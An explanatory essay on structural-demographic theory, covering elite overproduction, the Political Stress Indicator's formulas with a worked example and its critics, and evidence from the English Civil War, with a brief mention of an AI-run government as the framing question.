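# Elite overproduction, factional conflict and the stability of an AI regime

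## What is elite overproduction, and why might it break a state?

Elite overproduction occurs when a society has more elites and aspiring elites than it has positions and incomes to give them. The idea comes from structural-demographic theory (SDT), which explains revolutions and civil wars by slow changes in a country's population, elites and public finances. Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist, began work on the theory in 1979. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, later extended it and made elite overproduction its most famous part. Roughly, the theory is that a growing population makes ordinary people poorer and a minority richer. The newly rich and their children want rank and office, but there are too few offices, and the people who miss out turn against a government that is already running out of money.

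Elites here are people with power over others, whatever their merit. Turchin (2023), in *End Times*, suggests "power holders" as a more descriptive term and names four sources of this power: force, wealth, administrative office and persuasion. A general and a newspaper columnist can both be elites. This definition is loose but good enough for a causal explanation. Counting elites requires a narrower one, and for the United States Turchin uses wealth as a proxy because money and power are closely linked there.

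An elite aspirant is someone who wants such a position and has some of the means to get it. In Peter Turchin's *Structural-Demographic Theory*, an outline on his website, aspirants include people with new money or new degrees, and the younger sons of established families, who stand to lose the rank they grew up with. Many who fail presumably accept it. Those who turn radical and organise against the existing rulers form a counter-elite.

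Turchin explains the surplus with a version of musical chairs in which ten chairs stand for positions of power. Eleven people play the first round, and one is left standing. The organiser then keeps the ten chairs but raises the number of players to twenty, then thirty. The number of players has not quite tripled, but the number of losers has gone from one to twenty. Eventually someone stops circling, waits beside a chair and shoves the others away. When the others notice, the game turns into a fight.

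Governments can create new posts, and *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History* (Turchin, 2013) assumes that the total number of government posts grows about as fast as the population. But the numbers of some posts are fixed. The United States has one president, nine Supreme Court justices and a hundred senators, however many people want those jobs. Economists call such posts positional goods, meaning goods that one person can have only if others do not. The theory can apply even when the total number of posts grows, as long as the number of aspirants grows faster, but it also needs a reason why that would happen.

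### From a growing population to a broken state

Goldstone developed the theory for farming societies. When population grows faster than the yield of the land in such a society, food prices rise. Rents go up because more families compete for each plot, and wages fall behind prices because more people look for work. SDT's term for this is popular immiseration. Families without land move to the towns, where crowds gather more easily and the authorities have less control. A population that has grown quickly is also young, and Turchin regards people in their twenties as especially open to radical ideas.

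Landowners and employers benefit from all this. Elite incomes rise, and some commoners who are clever, hard-working or lucky make enough money to try to join the elite. More people enter the elite than drop out of it. Births in elite families also increase its size, especially where rich men take several wives. Meanwhile, the rich compete to display their wealth, which raises the income a family needs to count as elite, so a family can be richer than its grandparents were and still be losing status.

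Elites can take only so much of a country's output. Beyond some point, adding more elites shrinks the average share, and by then there are too few offices as well. Families attach themselves to powerful patrons, and the patrons' networks fight over appointments. Established elites often respond by excluding newcomers. Turchin's examples are early Rome, where the patricians closed their ranks and faced a long struggle with wealthy plebeians, and Venice, where the ruling families began to close the Great Council to newcomers in 1297. Venice is an awkward example because the republic lasted another five centuries. Exclusion is dangerous because failed aspirants have some money or schooling, useful connections, and a grievance against specific officeholders.

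Population growth also strains the state's finances. The army and bureaucracy grow with the population, and rising prices make both more expensive. Revenue from existing taxes lags behind inflation, and both elites and peasants resist new taxes. Impoverished elites add to the strain by pressing the government for salaried posts. Turchin gives the example of the French Assembly of Notables, which rejected the crown's proposals for fixing the budget on the eve of the Revolution. Its members did not intend to start a revolution, and many of them were executed in it.

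At this stage the separate troubles make each other worse. Counter-elites can recruit followers among people whose living standards have fallen, and a government that cannot pay its soldiers cannot rely on them against either group. In Turchin's account, the state eventually breaks down. It goes bankrupt and loses control of the military, elites lead regional and national rebellions, and ordinary people revolt too. The disorder then changes the conditions that caused it. People have fewer children, epidemics spread, and peasants abandon fields that are too far from a stronghold. The population stagnates or falls, and eventually growth can start again. Turchin calls this movement from order to disorder a secular cycle and says it typically lasts two to three centuries.

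To keep track of these effects, Peter Turchin divides a society into three compartments: the general population, the elites and the state. Each has a size, an economic condition and a set of beliefs, and each affects the other two. Population growth, for instance, strains the treasury by raising army costs and by increasing the number of impoverished elites who want state salaries. The three compartments together produce political instability, which in turn changes them. Goldstone's Political Stress Indicator (PSI) combines a measure of pressure from each compartment into a single number.

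In an industrial economy, the amount of farmland no longer decides how many people can earn a living, so Turchin restates the theory's first step in terms of the supply of and demand for labour. When there are more workers than employers want, wages lag, employers gain, and the number of rich people and elite aspirants grows. Births can cause this surplus, but so can migration and the movement of jobs abroad. The restatement makes the theory applicable to modern countries but less precise. In a peasant kingdom, population growth drove everything else and historians could look it up, whereas many different things can shift the balance of a modern labour market.

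### Why elites matter more than poverty

Critics have often taken SDT for a variant of the theory of Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued at the end of the eighteenth century that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Turchin answers with a case in which the two theories make different predictions. The Black Death killed a large part of Western Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. On a Malthusian view, the survivors, with more land each, should soon have enjoyed better living standards and political calm, and their numbers should have recovered. Instead, about a century of political instability followed.

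His explanation is that the plague removed the surplus of peasants but left a surplus of nobles, who were armed and now had fewer tenants to support them. It took several generations of civil war, low birth rates and families losing rank to reduce the nobility to a size the land could support. If that is right, peace comes when elite overproduction ends, and relief for the poor is not enough. This is a good argument against the simple Malthusian view, but it does less to establish SDT, because a theory that allows a delay of several generations can fit many outcomes, and because fourteenth-century kings had other reasons for going to war.

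Goldstone reached the same emphasis by asking how governments with armies, large bureaucracies and great financial resources could lose control, as he recounts in *Demographic Structural Theory* (Goldstone, 2017), a retrospective on the theory. He compared revolutions with more limited events such as peasant risings, strikes, urban riots and coups, and found conflict at every level at once only in revolutions. Peasants fought landlords, workers fought employers, and elites fought the state as well as each other over faction, religion and rank. Popular misery is also present in many of the smaller events, so it cannot be what sets revolutions apart.

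Poverty still matters, because cheap labour enriches the elites, and a counter-elite with no discontented people to recruit remains a small group of disappointed men. But elites are involved at nearly every stage, since they benefit from low wages, oppose taxes, seek posts and lead revolts. Turchin reports that elite overproduction is one of the most reliable predictors of state collapse. He bases this on his own work with the historian Sergey Nefedov, so the finding comes from the theory's advocates.

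### Slow pressures and sudden triggers

In his 1991 book, Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, and the comparison is still used in SDT. Strain builds up along a fault for decades until a small slip sets off a rupture. Most small slips come to nothing, and the few that lead to disaster do so because of the strain already there. In politics, the strain consists of falling wages, surplus elites and public debt, and the slip, or trigger, may be a famine, a killing or a lost battle. SDT is meant to explain the strain, not the triggers. Turchin treats triggers as random and thinks it futile to try to predict exactly when or where a revolution will break out.

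Hidden opposition also makes it hard to predict when a state will break down. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that opponents of a regime hide their views until it looks weak, because honesty is dangerous before then, so even a careful observer may see nothing coming. Goldstone finds this too pessimistic. He replies that even if opinions are hidden, observers can see debts, wages, social mobility and the number of new aspirants to elite positions, and can at least judge from these whether a country is at high or low risk.

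The comparison makes the theory harder to refute. If the pressure is high and no revolution comes, a defender can always answer that no trigger occurred, so one quiet country proves little either way. A fair test would check whether, over many societies and long periods, breakdowns cluster where the measured pressure was high. Goldstone also hopes that historians can work out which kinds of event have set off crises in vulnerable societies, which would leave less of the explanation to chance.

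Unlike rock, people can also influence what happens. Goldstone allows for this in a second image, of a man wandering at random on a plain that ends in a cliff. No one can predict which step will take him over the edge, but he can still walk away from it. A government can likewise move away from danger by repairing its finances or shifting income towards the middle and working classes.

### Where the idea came from

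The worry about too many candidates for too few posts is much older than SDT. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, warned in an essay on sedition against educating more scholars than there were posts for them. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville remarked in 1840 on the "innumerable multitude" of Americans who were trying to rise above the condition they were born to. He thought their ambitions mostly modest, but he was alarmed by the habit, in some European democracies, of seeking advancement through government jobs. His reasoning included most of what SDT says about elites, though not its demography. He argued that because there can never be enough posts for everyone who wants one, a government that encourages people to seek them creates a permanent opposition, which may eventually want to overturn the constitution.

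Two scholars took up parts of the argument in the 1960s. The historian Lawrence Stone, in a 1965 book on the English aristocracy, connected the growing number of elite aspirants with the conflicts that led to the English Civil War. The political scientist Samuel Huntington warned that political order decays when education and social mobility raise more people than a country's institutions can absorb. Huntington emphasized weak institutions, so his approach is to ask first why a government failed to make room for these people, and then why so many wanted to enter.

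Goldstone added a common cause for all these troubles, which by his own account he found by accident. As a graduate student at Harvard, he had noticed that revolutions come in waves, including one in the middle of the seventeenth century and another in the decades around 1800. If state crises, elite quarrels and popular grievances had moved independently, there should have been no such waves, but he didn't know what could drive them all together. In the autumn of 1978, the course he was due to work on as a teaching assistant was cancelled. He needed the income, and the only sociology course that still wanted an assistant was on American family demography, which didn't interest him.

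The course dealt with the baby boom, the surge in American births after the Second World War. Goldstone saw in it, on a smaller scale, the trends he had been finding before revolutions: many young people open to new ideologies, pressure on jobs and prices, a rush into higher education, and a government in deficit because it was paying for the Vietnam War and for new housing and schools at once. He spent several weeks of the next winter in the library reading population histories. He found that population had grown substantially for half a century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. It had hardly grown in the quiet periods, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760. The quiet periods are the stronger evidence, because growth before revolutions would mean little if populations had been growing all the time.

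Goldstone's dissertation committee rejected the proposal. One member was Theda Skocpol, who soon became a leading authority on revolutions and traced them to military and economic competition between states. As he remembers it, she told him that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure. She added that the data were probably too poor, that he lacked the training to analyse them, and that no one would care if he succeeded.

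The remark about animals matters most for the theory, because it is a strong objection to a purely Malthusian account. Goldstone replied, and had to repeat to a journal that first turned him down, that population affects politics through institutions. The people in his account have reasons and make choices, and none of them rebels simply because the country is crowded. A younger son joins a conspiracy because the court has no post for him, and landowners refuse a tax because their own incomes are under strain. But the objection still has some force. These pressures do not determine what people will fight for or which side they will take, so religion and political ideas must help explain those choices. Goldstone himself notes that in the English case, supporters of king and Parliament came from the same regions and classes, and often from the same families.

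Goldstone narrowed his thesis to England, got his doctorate, and spent most of the next decade extending the work to other countries. In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), he argued that European monarchies and Asian empires broke down in the same way, when population change overwhelmed inflexible institutions. Cambridge University Press turned the manuscript down. The University of California Press accepted it but kept population change out of the subtitle for fear of putting off historians. Sociologists gave the book their association's main prize, but historians mostly rejected it. Lawrence Stone, whose own work on aspirants had anticipated part of the argument, wrote the most damaging review. In the *New York Review of Books*, Stone complained that the approach was too sweeping.

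The revival came largely from outside history departments. Turchin had worked on the population cycles of beetles, mice and deer, and from 2003 he applied the same kind of mathematics to states. Turchin and Nefedov's *Secular Cycles* (2009) tested the theory's predictions on medieval and early modern England, France and Russia, and on ancient Rome. Working in Russia, Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues studied countries that were just escaping from Malthusian poverty. They argued that the escape itself can destabilise a country, because it produces an unusually large generation of young adults some twenty years later. Demographic explanations of revolt finally found a wide audience when educated and underemployed young people took to the streets in the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011.

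All these accounts are about human rivals competing for scarce positions. An AI regime, meaning a government whose decisions AI systems make or carry out, might have no such rivals, or it might have new ones.

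## How does the theory turn elite competition into numbers?

SDT has so many moving parts that a verbal account can't easily show whether its conclusions follow from its premises. Equations make this easier to check. Goldstone published the first Political Stress Indicator (PSI) in 1986, for the English Revolution of the seventeenth century. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, kept Goldstone's reasoning but changed the formulas. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the version behind their American forecast, and Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*, applied the same model to Britain. The indicator is a product of three numbers:

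PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) represents pressure from the general population, elite mobilisation potential (EMP) represents competition among elites, and state fiscal distress (SFD) represents the weakness of the government.

### Pressure from the population and the state

MMP = (1/w) × (urban share of the population) × (share of the population aged 20 to 29)

Here w is the relative wage, meaning a typical worker's pay divided by GDP per head (GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year). So 1/w rises when pay grows more slowly than GDP per head, even if workers can buy more than before. For example, if GDP per head doubles while pay rises by half, w falls by a quarter. The other two terms account for crowded towns and a young population.

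Peter Turchin uses the pay of production workers as his measure of wages. The median wage would suit him best, but the figures go back only a few decades. He avoids the labour share, which economists often use and which is total wages divided by GDP, because total wages include the salaries of chief executives and corporate lawyers, whom he counts as elites.

SFD = (public debt / GDP) × (1 − T)

T is the proportion of people who trust the government, so 1 − T is the proportion who don't. In an earlier draft, Turchin considered using the share of state revenue spent on servicing debt, which is closer to the idea of a state going bankrupt. He dropped this measure because investors can lose confidence overnight and nobody can predict when. For the United States, he and Korotayev use a Pew Research Center poll question and count people as distrustful if they trust Washington only some of the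 time or never. Pew first asked the question in 1958, so their index starts then.

### Pressure from the elites

EMP = (1/ε) × (e/s)

In this formula, e is the proportion of the population who are elites, s is the number of government employees per head of population, and ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per head. The term 1/ε represents competition for money, which rises when the average elite income falls relative to GDP per head. The term e/s is the number of elites per government job, and represents competition for office.

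The measure of office is crude. It counts every government employee equally, so hiring a postal clerk lowers EMP as much as creating an ambassadorship. Senate and Supreme Court seats, which people fight over hardest, make almost no difference to s because there are so few of them.

Turchin and Korotayev also lack a yearly count of American elites, so they calculate e and ε from the relative wage. Turchin starts from the two things that change the number of elites, which are births and deaths in elite families and movement between the elite and everyone else. He assumes that in modern times elite families grow at the same rate as other families. Births and deaths then have no effect on the elite's share of the population, and only social mobility is left:

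de/dt = μ0 × (w0 − w) / w

The left side is the change in e per year. On the right, w0 is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ0 sets how strongly mobility responds to wages. When w is below w0, employers keep more of what their workers produce, so more commoners get rich and e grows. If w is above w0, e shrinks because more people leave the elite than join it.

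To get elite income, take GDP and subtract the total wage bill. Turchin assumes that the elites divide what remains among themselves, so dividing this surplus by the number of elites gives the average elite income. Dividing again by GDP per head gives ε. The result simplifies because the wage bill, as a fraction of GDP, equals λw, where λ is the proportion of the population who work:

ε = (1 − λw) / e

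Since children and old people mostly don't work, λ is about 0.5. If w is 1, workers receive half the country's output and elites the other half. If elites are 1 per cent of the population, the average elite income is 50 times GDP per head.

The simple formula leaves nothing for the government. Turchin thinks that is acceptable for the United States in the nineteenth century, when the state accounted for only a few per cent of GDP. He says the twentieth century needs a more elaborate version with separate accounts for the state and the private sector, but the model of modern America still uses the simple one.

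Putting the formula for ε into the one for EMP gives:

EMP = e² / (s × (1 − λw))

If s and w stay the same, doubling the elite share makes EMP four times as large. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, object that this counts e twice. The objection has some force, since Turchin leaves the share of young people out of EMP to avoid counting it twice in the PSI. In his defence, extra elites do two kinds of harm in the theory, because they reduce the average income and add to the candidates for each office. But the square comes from how the formulas combine. Turchin did not estimate it from data on conflict, so doubling the number of elites might in reality have a much smaller or a larger effect.

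### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 0.5, w0 is 1 and μ0 is 0.002 per year, the value Turchin uses for the decades before the American Civil War. Government jobs per head stay constant. The relative wage w starts at 1 and elites start at 1 per cent of the population, so e is 0.01. We scale EMP so that it equals 1 at the start. The relative wage then drops to 0.8 and stays there for twenty years.

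The drop in wages raises the elites' share of output, 1 − λw, from 0.5 to 0.6. The number of elites hasn't changed yet, so each has more money and EMP falls to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. From then on, e grows each year by 0.002 × 0.2/0.8, which is 0.0005. After twenty years e has doubled to 0.02, which multiplies EMP by four, from 0.83 to 3.33.

The last column of the table shows the whole PSI, assuming debt, trust, the urban share and the share of young people don't change. The last row shows what happens if wages then recover.

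| Time | w | Elite share (e) | Elite income (ε) | EMP | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in wages | 1.0 | 1.0% | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just after it | 0.8 | 1.0% | 60 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Ten years later | 0.8 | 1.5% | 40 | 1.88 | 2.34 |
| Twenty years later | 0.8 | 2.0% | 30 | 3.33 | 4.17 |
| Wages return to their old level | 1.0 | 2.0% | 25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The elites' average income first rises from 50 to 60 times GDP per head, but it is back at 50 after four years and down to 30 after twenty. The theory predicts this rise and fall because cheap labour enriches the elites at once, while newcomers join them gradually. In a real country wages would decline gradually, so the peak would be lower and less sharp than in the table.

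Turchin expects the largest fortunes to keep growing while much of the elite falls behind, so ε, an average, can fall even as billionaires get richer. Anyone testing the prediction therefore needs incomes for the elite as a whole, and has to decide who counts as elite.

In the last row of the table, higher wages make EMP worse because the elites now share half of the output instead of 60 per cent, and there are still twice as many of them as at the start. MMP falls when wages recover, so the PSI improves, but only from 4.17 to 4.00. To bring the elite share back down to 1 per cent, the relative wage would have to rise above its old level and stay there. At a relative wage of 1.25, this would take twenty-five years. These figures illustrate the argument about the Black Death that relief for the poor does not remove the surplus of elites.

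### From farmland to civil war

The example did not explain why wages fell. Turchin gives a reason in his model of the years before the Civil War, which covers Massachusetts, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey from 1790. The rural population grows by 2.5 per cent a year until it approaches 3.5 million, about as many people as the land could support. After that, more and more of the surplus population moves to the cities. Urban demand for labour grows by 3 per cent a year. The relative wage depends on the ratio of this demand to the urban population.

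At first, demand for labour grows faster than the urban population, and the relative wage rises. Around 1820, migrants begin to outnumber new jobs, and the relative wage starts to fall. Elites make up 1 per cent of the urban population at the start. Their share barely rises before 1840, then reaches 2 per cent by 1860. The PSI stays low until 1840, begins to climb, and rises sharply in the 1850s.

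The model explains how wages can turn from rising to falling without any outside shock, even though the growth rates and the limit on farmland stay constant. With a verbal account, one could only assert that this would happen. But the match with history is less impressive than it looks, because Turchin chose several of the settings while looking at the same data. He acknowledges this for the population figures, describing the good fit there as a check that the model behaves reasonably.

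In both this model and the one for the twentieth century, relative wages start to fall about twenty years before the elite share starts to rise. The lag occurs because, in the equation for e, the elite share grows only when w is below w0. If wages begin well above w0, they can fall for years before the elite share rises. The modeller's choice of w0 therefore affects the date at which elite overproduction begins, though Turchin reports that, in the twentieth-century model, reasonable values move the turning point by only a few years.

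### Why multiply?

The theory multiplies MMP, EMP and SFD, so moderate trouble everywhere can score higher than severe trouble among the elites alone. For example, two countries might both start with all three factors at 1. In the first, each factor rises to 2. In the second, EMP rises to 4 and the others stay at 1. Multiplying the factors gives 8 for the first country and 4 for the second, whereas adding them would give 6 for both. Multiplying fits Goldstone's observation that only revolutions bring conflict at every level of society at once.

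If any factor is zero, so is the PSI. A government with no debt would be perfectly safe however many angry elites it faced, and so would a heavily indebted government that everyone trusted. This is absurd if taken literally, though real values rarely get close to zero. Turchin's own American case is a more serious problem. The federal government had no fiscal crisis before the Civil War, so he holds SFD constant and calculates the PSI from the other two factors. That is mathematically harmless, because he is interested only in how the PSI changes over time. But the worst breakdown in American history still occurred without one of the three pressures, which is evidence against the idea that all three have to coincide.

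Multiplying also gives the three factors equal weight. In a footnote to his draft, Turchin says it would be better to raise each factor to its own power, as economists do when they model how labour and capital combine in production. He has no evidence for choosing the powers, and he argues that they would make little difference because the three factors tend to rise and fall together. He is probably right about the general shape of the curve. However, if the factors always move together, we can't learn much from history about whether to multiply or add them.

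Errors also multiply, so if the estimates of MMP, EMP and SFD are each 20 per cent too high, the PSI is 73 per cent too high. The PSI's absolute level has no meaning. A PSI of 30 may describe very different situations in Britain and America, and the equations contain no threshold at which a state breaks down.

### What the numbers measure

For the United States, Turchin and Korotayev take wages, the urban share, the share of people in their twenties, debt and trust from published statistics, and calculate only the elite variables from the formulas. Because μ0, w0 and λ are held constant, any change in e or ε must come from a change in the relative wage. Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, calls the elite variables "an algebraic manipulation of the relative wage" and finds that measured elite incomes rose steadily, whereas in the model they rise and fall.

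The relative wage therefore affects the PSI in three ways. A low w raises MMP directly, it enlarges the surplus that elites share, and each year that w stays below w0 adds to e. So the modern American PSI mostly measures how far and for how long wages have lagged behind output, multiplied by debt and distrust. A rising PSI may be a good warning of trouble, but it isn't independent evidence that there are too many elites, because its calculation doesn't include a count of them.

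Stachowiak and Pasek made such a count for Poland, where official statistics give pay by occupation. They classed managers, doctors, lawyers, professors and some other specialists as elites, and their count differed greatly from the number the equations gave. When they ran the equations on data going back to 1950, the calculated elite share reached 93 per cent of the population in the 1990s. Yet the same calculation produced a PSI that rose sharply in the 1970s and 1980s and peaked as the communist regime fell.

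They conclude that e measures something real, but not the number of elites. Because the equation adds up every year of low wages, they suggest reading e as accumulated resentment over unsatisfactory pay. This is a reasonable guess, but an awkward one for SDT, because if it is right, the PSI could predict unrest quite well even in a country with no surplus of elites.

A more basic fault is that the equation for e doesn't keep the elite share between zero and 100 per cent. If wages stay low for long enough, everyone joins the elite, and if they stay high, the elite share becomes negative. Equal rises and falls in wages don't cancel out either. With the settings of the worked example, twenty years at a relative wage of 0.8 add one percentage point to the elite share, but twenty years at 1.2 remove only two-thirds of a point. The elite would therefore slowly grow even if wages were normal on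 average. Stachowiak and Pasek propose multiplying the right side of the equation by e × (1 − e), which slows the change as the elite share approaches either limit.

Stachowiak and Pasek also complain that Turchin uses 0.002 for μ0 in the nineteenth century and 0.1 in the twentieth without explaining why. The reason may be a difference in units. Turchin's twentieth-century elite figures are an index with a pre-war average of 1, while his nineteenth-century figures start as an actual share of 0.01. A quantity near 1 needs much larger yearly changes than one near 0.01. Stachowiak and Pasek apply the value of 0.1 to an elite share that they set at 10 per cent in 1990. If the units do differ, this would exaggerate every movement and could account for some of their strangest results. Correcting the value wouldn't fix the missing limits or the drift.

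### What the equations leave out

The PSI describes one country at a time. Turchin and Korotayev note that it leaves out neighbours who stir up rebellion, sudden rises in world food prices, and successful revolutions in similar countries. Stachowiak and Pasek add that it also leaves out emigration. Poland had a large generation of people in their twenties around 2006, which raised its MMP, but it had joined the European Union in 2004 and many of them emigrated. The share of Polish emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20 per cent to over 40 per cent, and no upheaval followed in Poland.

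The PSI also leaves out beliefs, except for trust in government. It has no term for religion, nationalism or disputes over rights, so it can't show what people are angry about or how bitterly they disagree. Stachowiak and Pasek point to the mass protests after Poland restricted abortion, which their index does not reflect. The model of the 1850s even leaves out slavery. It derives the pressure for a civil war from farmland, wages and ambitious manufacturers in four northern states. Turchin concentrates on the North because, he argues, most of the structural pressure came from there, while the South was mainly on the defensive. Even if he is right, the equations can at most explain why American politics became so unstable, not why the country divided as it did.

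### How feedbacks produce secular cycles

The equations for the PSI can't generate a secular cycle, because falling wages raise the PSI but a high PSI doesn't lead to deaths, abandoned villages or ruined noble families in the model. Turchin calls such a model "dynamically incomplete" and uses it to explain a rise in pressure over some decades. To study several centuries, he and others build models in which instability affects its own causes. They keep these models very simple, since a large model needs many numbers that nobody can measure, and a small error in one of them can change the whole result.

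In a farming society, population growth leads to violence, which then reduces both the population and the area under cultivation. If these effects were immediate, population and violence might settle into a balance. But elite numbers adjust slowly. There are still too many elites when the population begins to shrink, so the fighting continues and the population falls further than it otherwise would. By the time elite numbers have fallen, land is plentiful and wages are high. Peace returns, and the population grows for several generations before the cycle repeats.

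These cycles have no fixed length. Conquered land, better farming or a more favourable climate can prolong the growth and postpone the crisis. In Turchin's chronology of France, cycles run from 1150 to 1450, 1450 to 1660 and 1660 to 1870, so they last between 210 and 300 years. Because the length varies, he and Korotayev advise against forecasting a crisis by counting the years since the last one. The relevant evidence is the state of wages, elites and public finances.

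Turchin looked for cycles in an index of instability for Rome and France that historians compiled for a study published in 1937. Spectral analysis, a method for finding regular rhythms in a series of numbers, showed a long wave of about 333 years in both countries. That agrees with the theory, but each series covers only nine or ten centuries, or about three waves, and three repetitions could easily be a coincidence. The argument for secular cycles depends much more on whether wages, elite numbers and violence changed in the predicted order within each cycle.

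### The separate fifty-year cycle

The same analysis showed a shorter wave, of about 50 years in Rome and 67 in France. Turchin attributes it to a different process, which he calls the fathers-and-sons cycle, and models it as epidemiologists model a disease. People enter adult life as "naive". They may turn radical when they meet radicals or when political violence affects them, for instance by killing a friend. After a time, some radicals tire of the fighting and become moderates, who work for peace. A generation that has lived through a civil war contains many moderates and keeps the country peaceful. When its members retire, their replacements don't remember the war, and violence can spread again if the underlying pressures are still there.

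France during the Hundred Years War fits this well. The state collapsed under John II (1350–64), recovered under his son Charles V, collapsed again under Charles VI, and recovered for good under Charles VII (1422–61). The statistical evidence is weaker. The historians' index has one value for every twenty-five years, so the shortest cycle it can show is fifty years long, with alternating high and low values. Random variation can produce much the same pattern. Turchin's figures for China don't show the shorter cycle at all, so it can't be a general feature of states.

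Turchin and Korotayev leave this fifty-year cycle out of the PSI for three reasons. They want a simple model of the forces that operate in every state, the 2010 forecast they were checking did not include the cycle, and including it would not have changed the forecast. American violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak was due around 2020 anyway. But this makes the forecast a poorer test of SDT, since one could have predicted unrest at about the same time from the cycle alone.

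## Did surplus elites cause the English Civil War and the Taiping Rebellion?

Turchin calculates the number of elites in modern America from wages, because nobody counts them every year. Historians of seventeenth-century England and of China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) have figures for peers, students, examination candidates and officeholders. They can check more directly whether too many people were competing for power before the English Civil War and the Taiping Rebellion, and whether the surplus did much to cause the wars.

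### Prices and royal revenue in England

The English Civil War broke out in 1642 between King Charles I and Parliament. Parliament's side won and executed the king in 1649, and England was a republic until the monarchy returned in 1660. Goldstone worked out his theory on this case. In his view, the trouble began more than a century earlier, when the population started to recover from the plague. Goldstone (1988), in *East and West in the Seventeenth Century*, puts the population at a little over 2 million around 1520 and more than 5 million in 1640. London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to about 400,000 in 1650.

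Harvests did not keep up. According to *Early Modern England*, a chapter of Turchin and Nefedov's *Secular Cycles*, the price of grain rose almost eightfold between 1500 and 1640, and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by more than 40 per cent. The share of labourers with no land beyond a cottage and its garden rose from 11 per cent before 1560 to 40 per cent after 1620. Goldstone used real wages in his measure of mass mobilisation potential (MMP) for England.

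Many historians blamed the inflation on silver from Spanish America. Goldstone objects that the amount of silver in England's coinage grew by only about a third in the sixteenth century, and that prices levelled off after 1650 although even more silver was arriving in Europe. Population growth, his own explanation, can make food more expensive relative to other goods, but the price of manufactures also tripled, and prices can't all rise together unless there is more money or people spend it faster. Goldstone argues that they spent it faster, because towns and markets were busier and more trade ran on credit. He also fitted a statistical model in which population, harvests and the passage of time account for 99 per cent of the variation in prices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since population and prices both rose for most of the period and two rising series nearly always fit each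 other well.

Inflation hurt the Crown because land taxes were based on old valuations, which the local gentry were supposed to update but usually resubmitted unchanged. Measured in wheat, royal revenue lost two-thirds of its value in the second half of the sixteenth century and stayed low until 1640. The Crown sold land worth £2.1 million between 1589 and 1635, but its debt still grew from £400,000 in 1603 to over £1 million in the 1630s. Goldstone used this history to score state fiscal distress (SFD) from 0 (adequate income and credit) to 4 (total bankruptcy). The scores look reasonable, but he assigned them knowing when the monarchy had collapsed.

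### Were there too many gentlemen?

Turchin and Nefedov compile historians' estimates of the number of elite families, meaning the titled nobility and landed gentry.

| Elite families | 1540 | 1640 | 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 60 | 160 | 170 |
| Baronets, knights and esquires | 1,300 | 4,400 | 3,000 |
| Lesser gentry | 5,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

These figures give about 2.3 elite families per thousand people in 1540 and 3.8 in 1640. By 1700 the number of elite families had dropped by a third, while the population was about the same. So the elite grew much faster than the population before the war and shrank after it, as SDT predicts.

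Some of the growth in the number of peers and baronets came from the Crown selling titles when it was short of money. It therefore partly reflects royal poverty, which the Political Stress Indicator (PSI) already counts under state fiscal distress (SFD). But three-quarters of the new families belonged to the lesser gentry, who had no such title to buy, so the sale of titles can't easily explain their increase.

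The evidence on elite incomes is more doubtful. The average income of a lesser gentleman would have bought about 14 tons of wheat in 1500, no more than 9 tons in 1640, and 22 tons in 1700, when there were fewer gentlemen. This pattern seems to fit the theory, but wheat was unusually expensive in 1640, and gentlemen also bought cloth, furniture and other goods whose prices had risen much less. The historian Lawrence Stone estimated that the average gentry family in Warwickshire lived nearly five times as well in the 1630s as in the 1530s. Unless Warwickshire was very unusual, many of the gentry were doing well on the eve of the war, and any of them who felt they had failed must have been comparing themselves with richer neighbours.

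Goldstone therefore also looked for signs of competition. University enrolments climbed in the second half of the sixteenth century and peaked around 1640. By the 1750s they had fallen below their pre-1600 level, so the peak was not just an early stage in the long growth of education. Lawsuits followed a similar course. Between 1640 and 1750 the number of gentry who sued or were sued in the Court of Common Pleas, one of the main royal courts, fell by more than 65 per cent. Turchin and Nefedov also cite duels and challenges. Letters and newsletters of the time mention 5 in the 1580s and 39 in the 1610s.

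A rise in enrolments does not by itself show a surplus of educated men, though, because the same number of students could fill a shortage in one generation and exceed the available posts in the next. The Church was short of priests after the Reformation. In the diocese of Canterbury, 107 of 274 recorded parishes had no clergyman in 1560, so the extra graduates at first filled vacancies. The universities did not produce more clergymen than there were parishes for until the seventeenth century.

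A better test is to compare the number of gentlemen with the number of posts they wanted, which one set of figures makes roughly possible. Justices of the peace were unpaid local magistrates, and holding the post marked a man as important in his county. Turchin and Nefedov cite counts for four counties, which had 96 justices in 1562, 166 in 1636 and 396 in 1702. The number of posts grew by about 70 per cent in the decades before the war, while the number of gentry families grew much faster. After the war, the posts more than doubled and the number of families fell. Four counties can't represent all of England, but these figures test the theory more directly than enrolments or duels do.

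Competition at court was fiercer still. George Villiers, Duke of Buckingham, was the favourite of both James I and Charles I, and from about 1617 until his death in 1628 he controlled most of the king's appointments and gifts. Anyone outside his circle had little hope of advancement. This supports SDT because it shows how men could come to resent specific people in power. It also suggests that how the king handed out posts mattered, as well as how many people wanted them.

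Goldstone multiplied his measures together to get the PSI. In his 2017 retrospective, he reports that the index was low and stable before the seventeenth century, rose sharply to a peak in 1640–1660 and then declined. But in a letter in The New York Review of Books in April 1993, he had put the peak in the 1630s, with high values in the 1640s, a slight fall in the 1650s and another rise in the 1660s. A peak in the 1630s, before the war, would make the index a warning sign. If the peak came during the war, the fighting may have caused some of the pressure, since civil wars ruin public finances.

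In either version, the PSI was low by the 1680s. Yet James II lost his throne in 1688, when his nephew invaded England with a Dutch army. Goldstone calls this a fairly mild event, and it was mild compared with the 1640s. The low PSI fits the fact that England did not fall apart, but it did not mean the king was safe from invasion.

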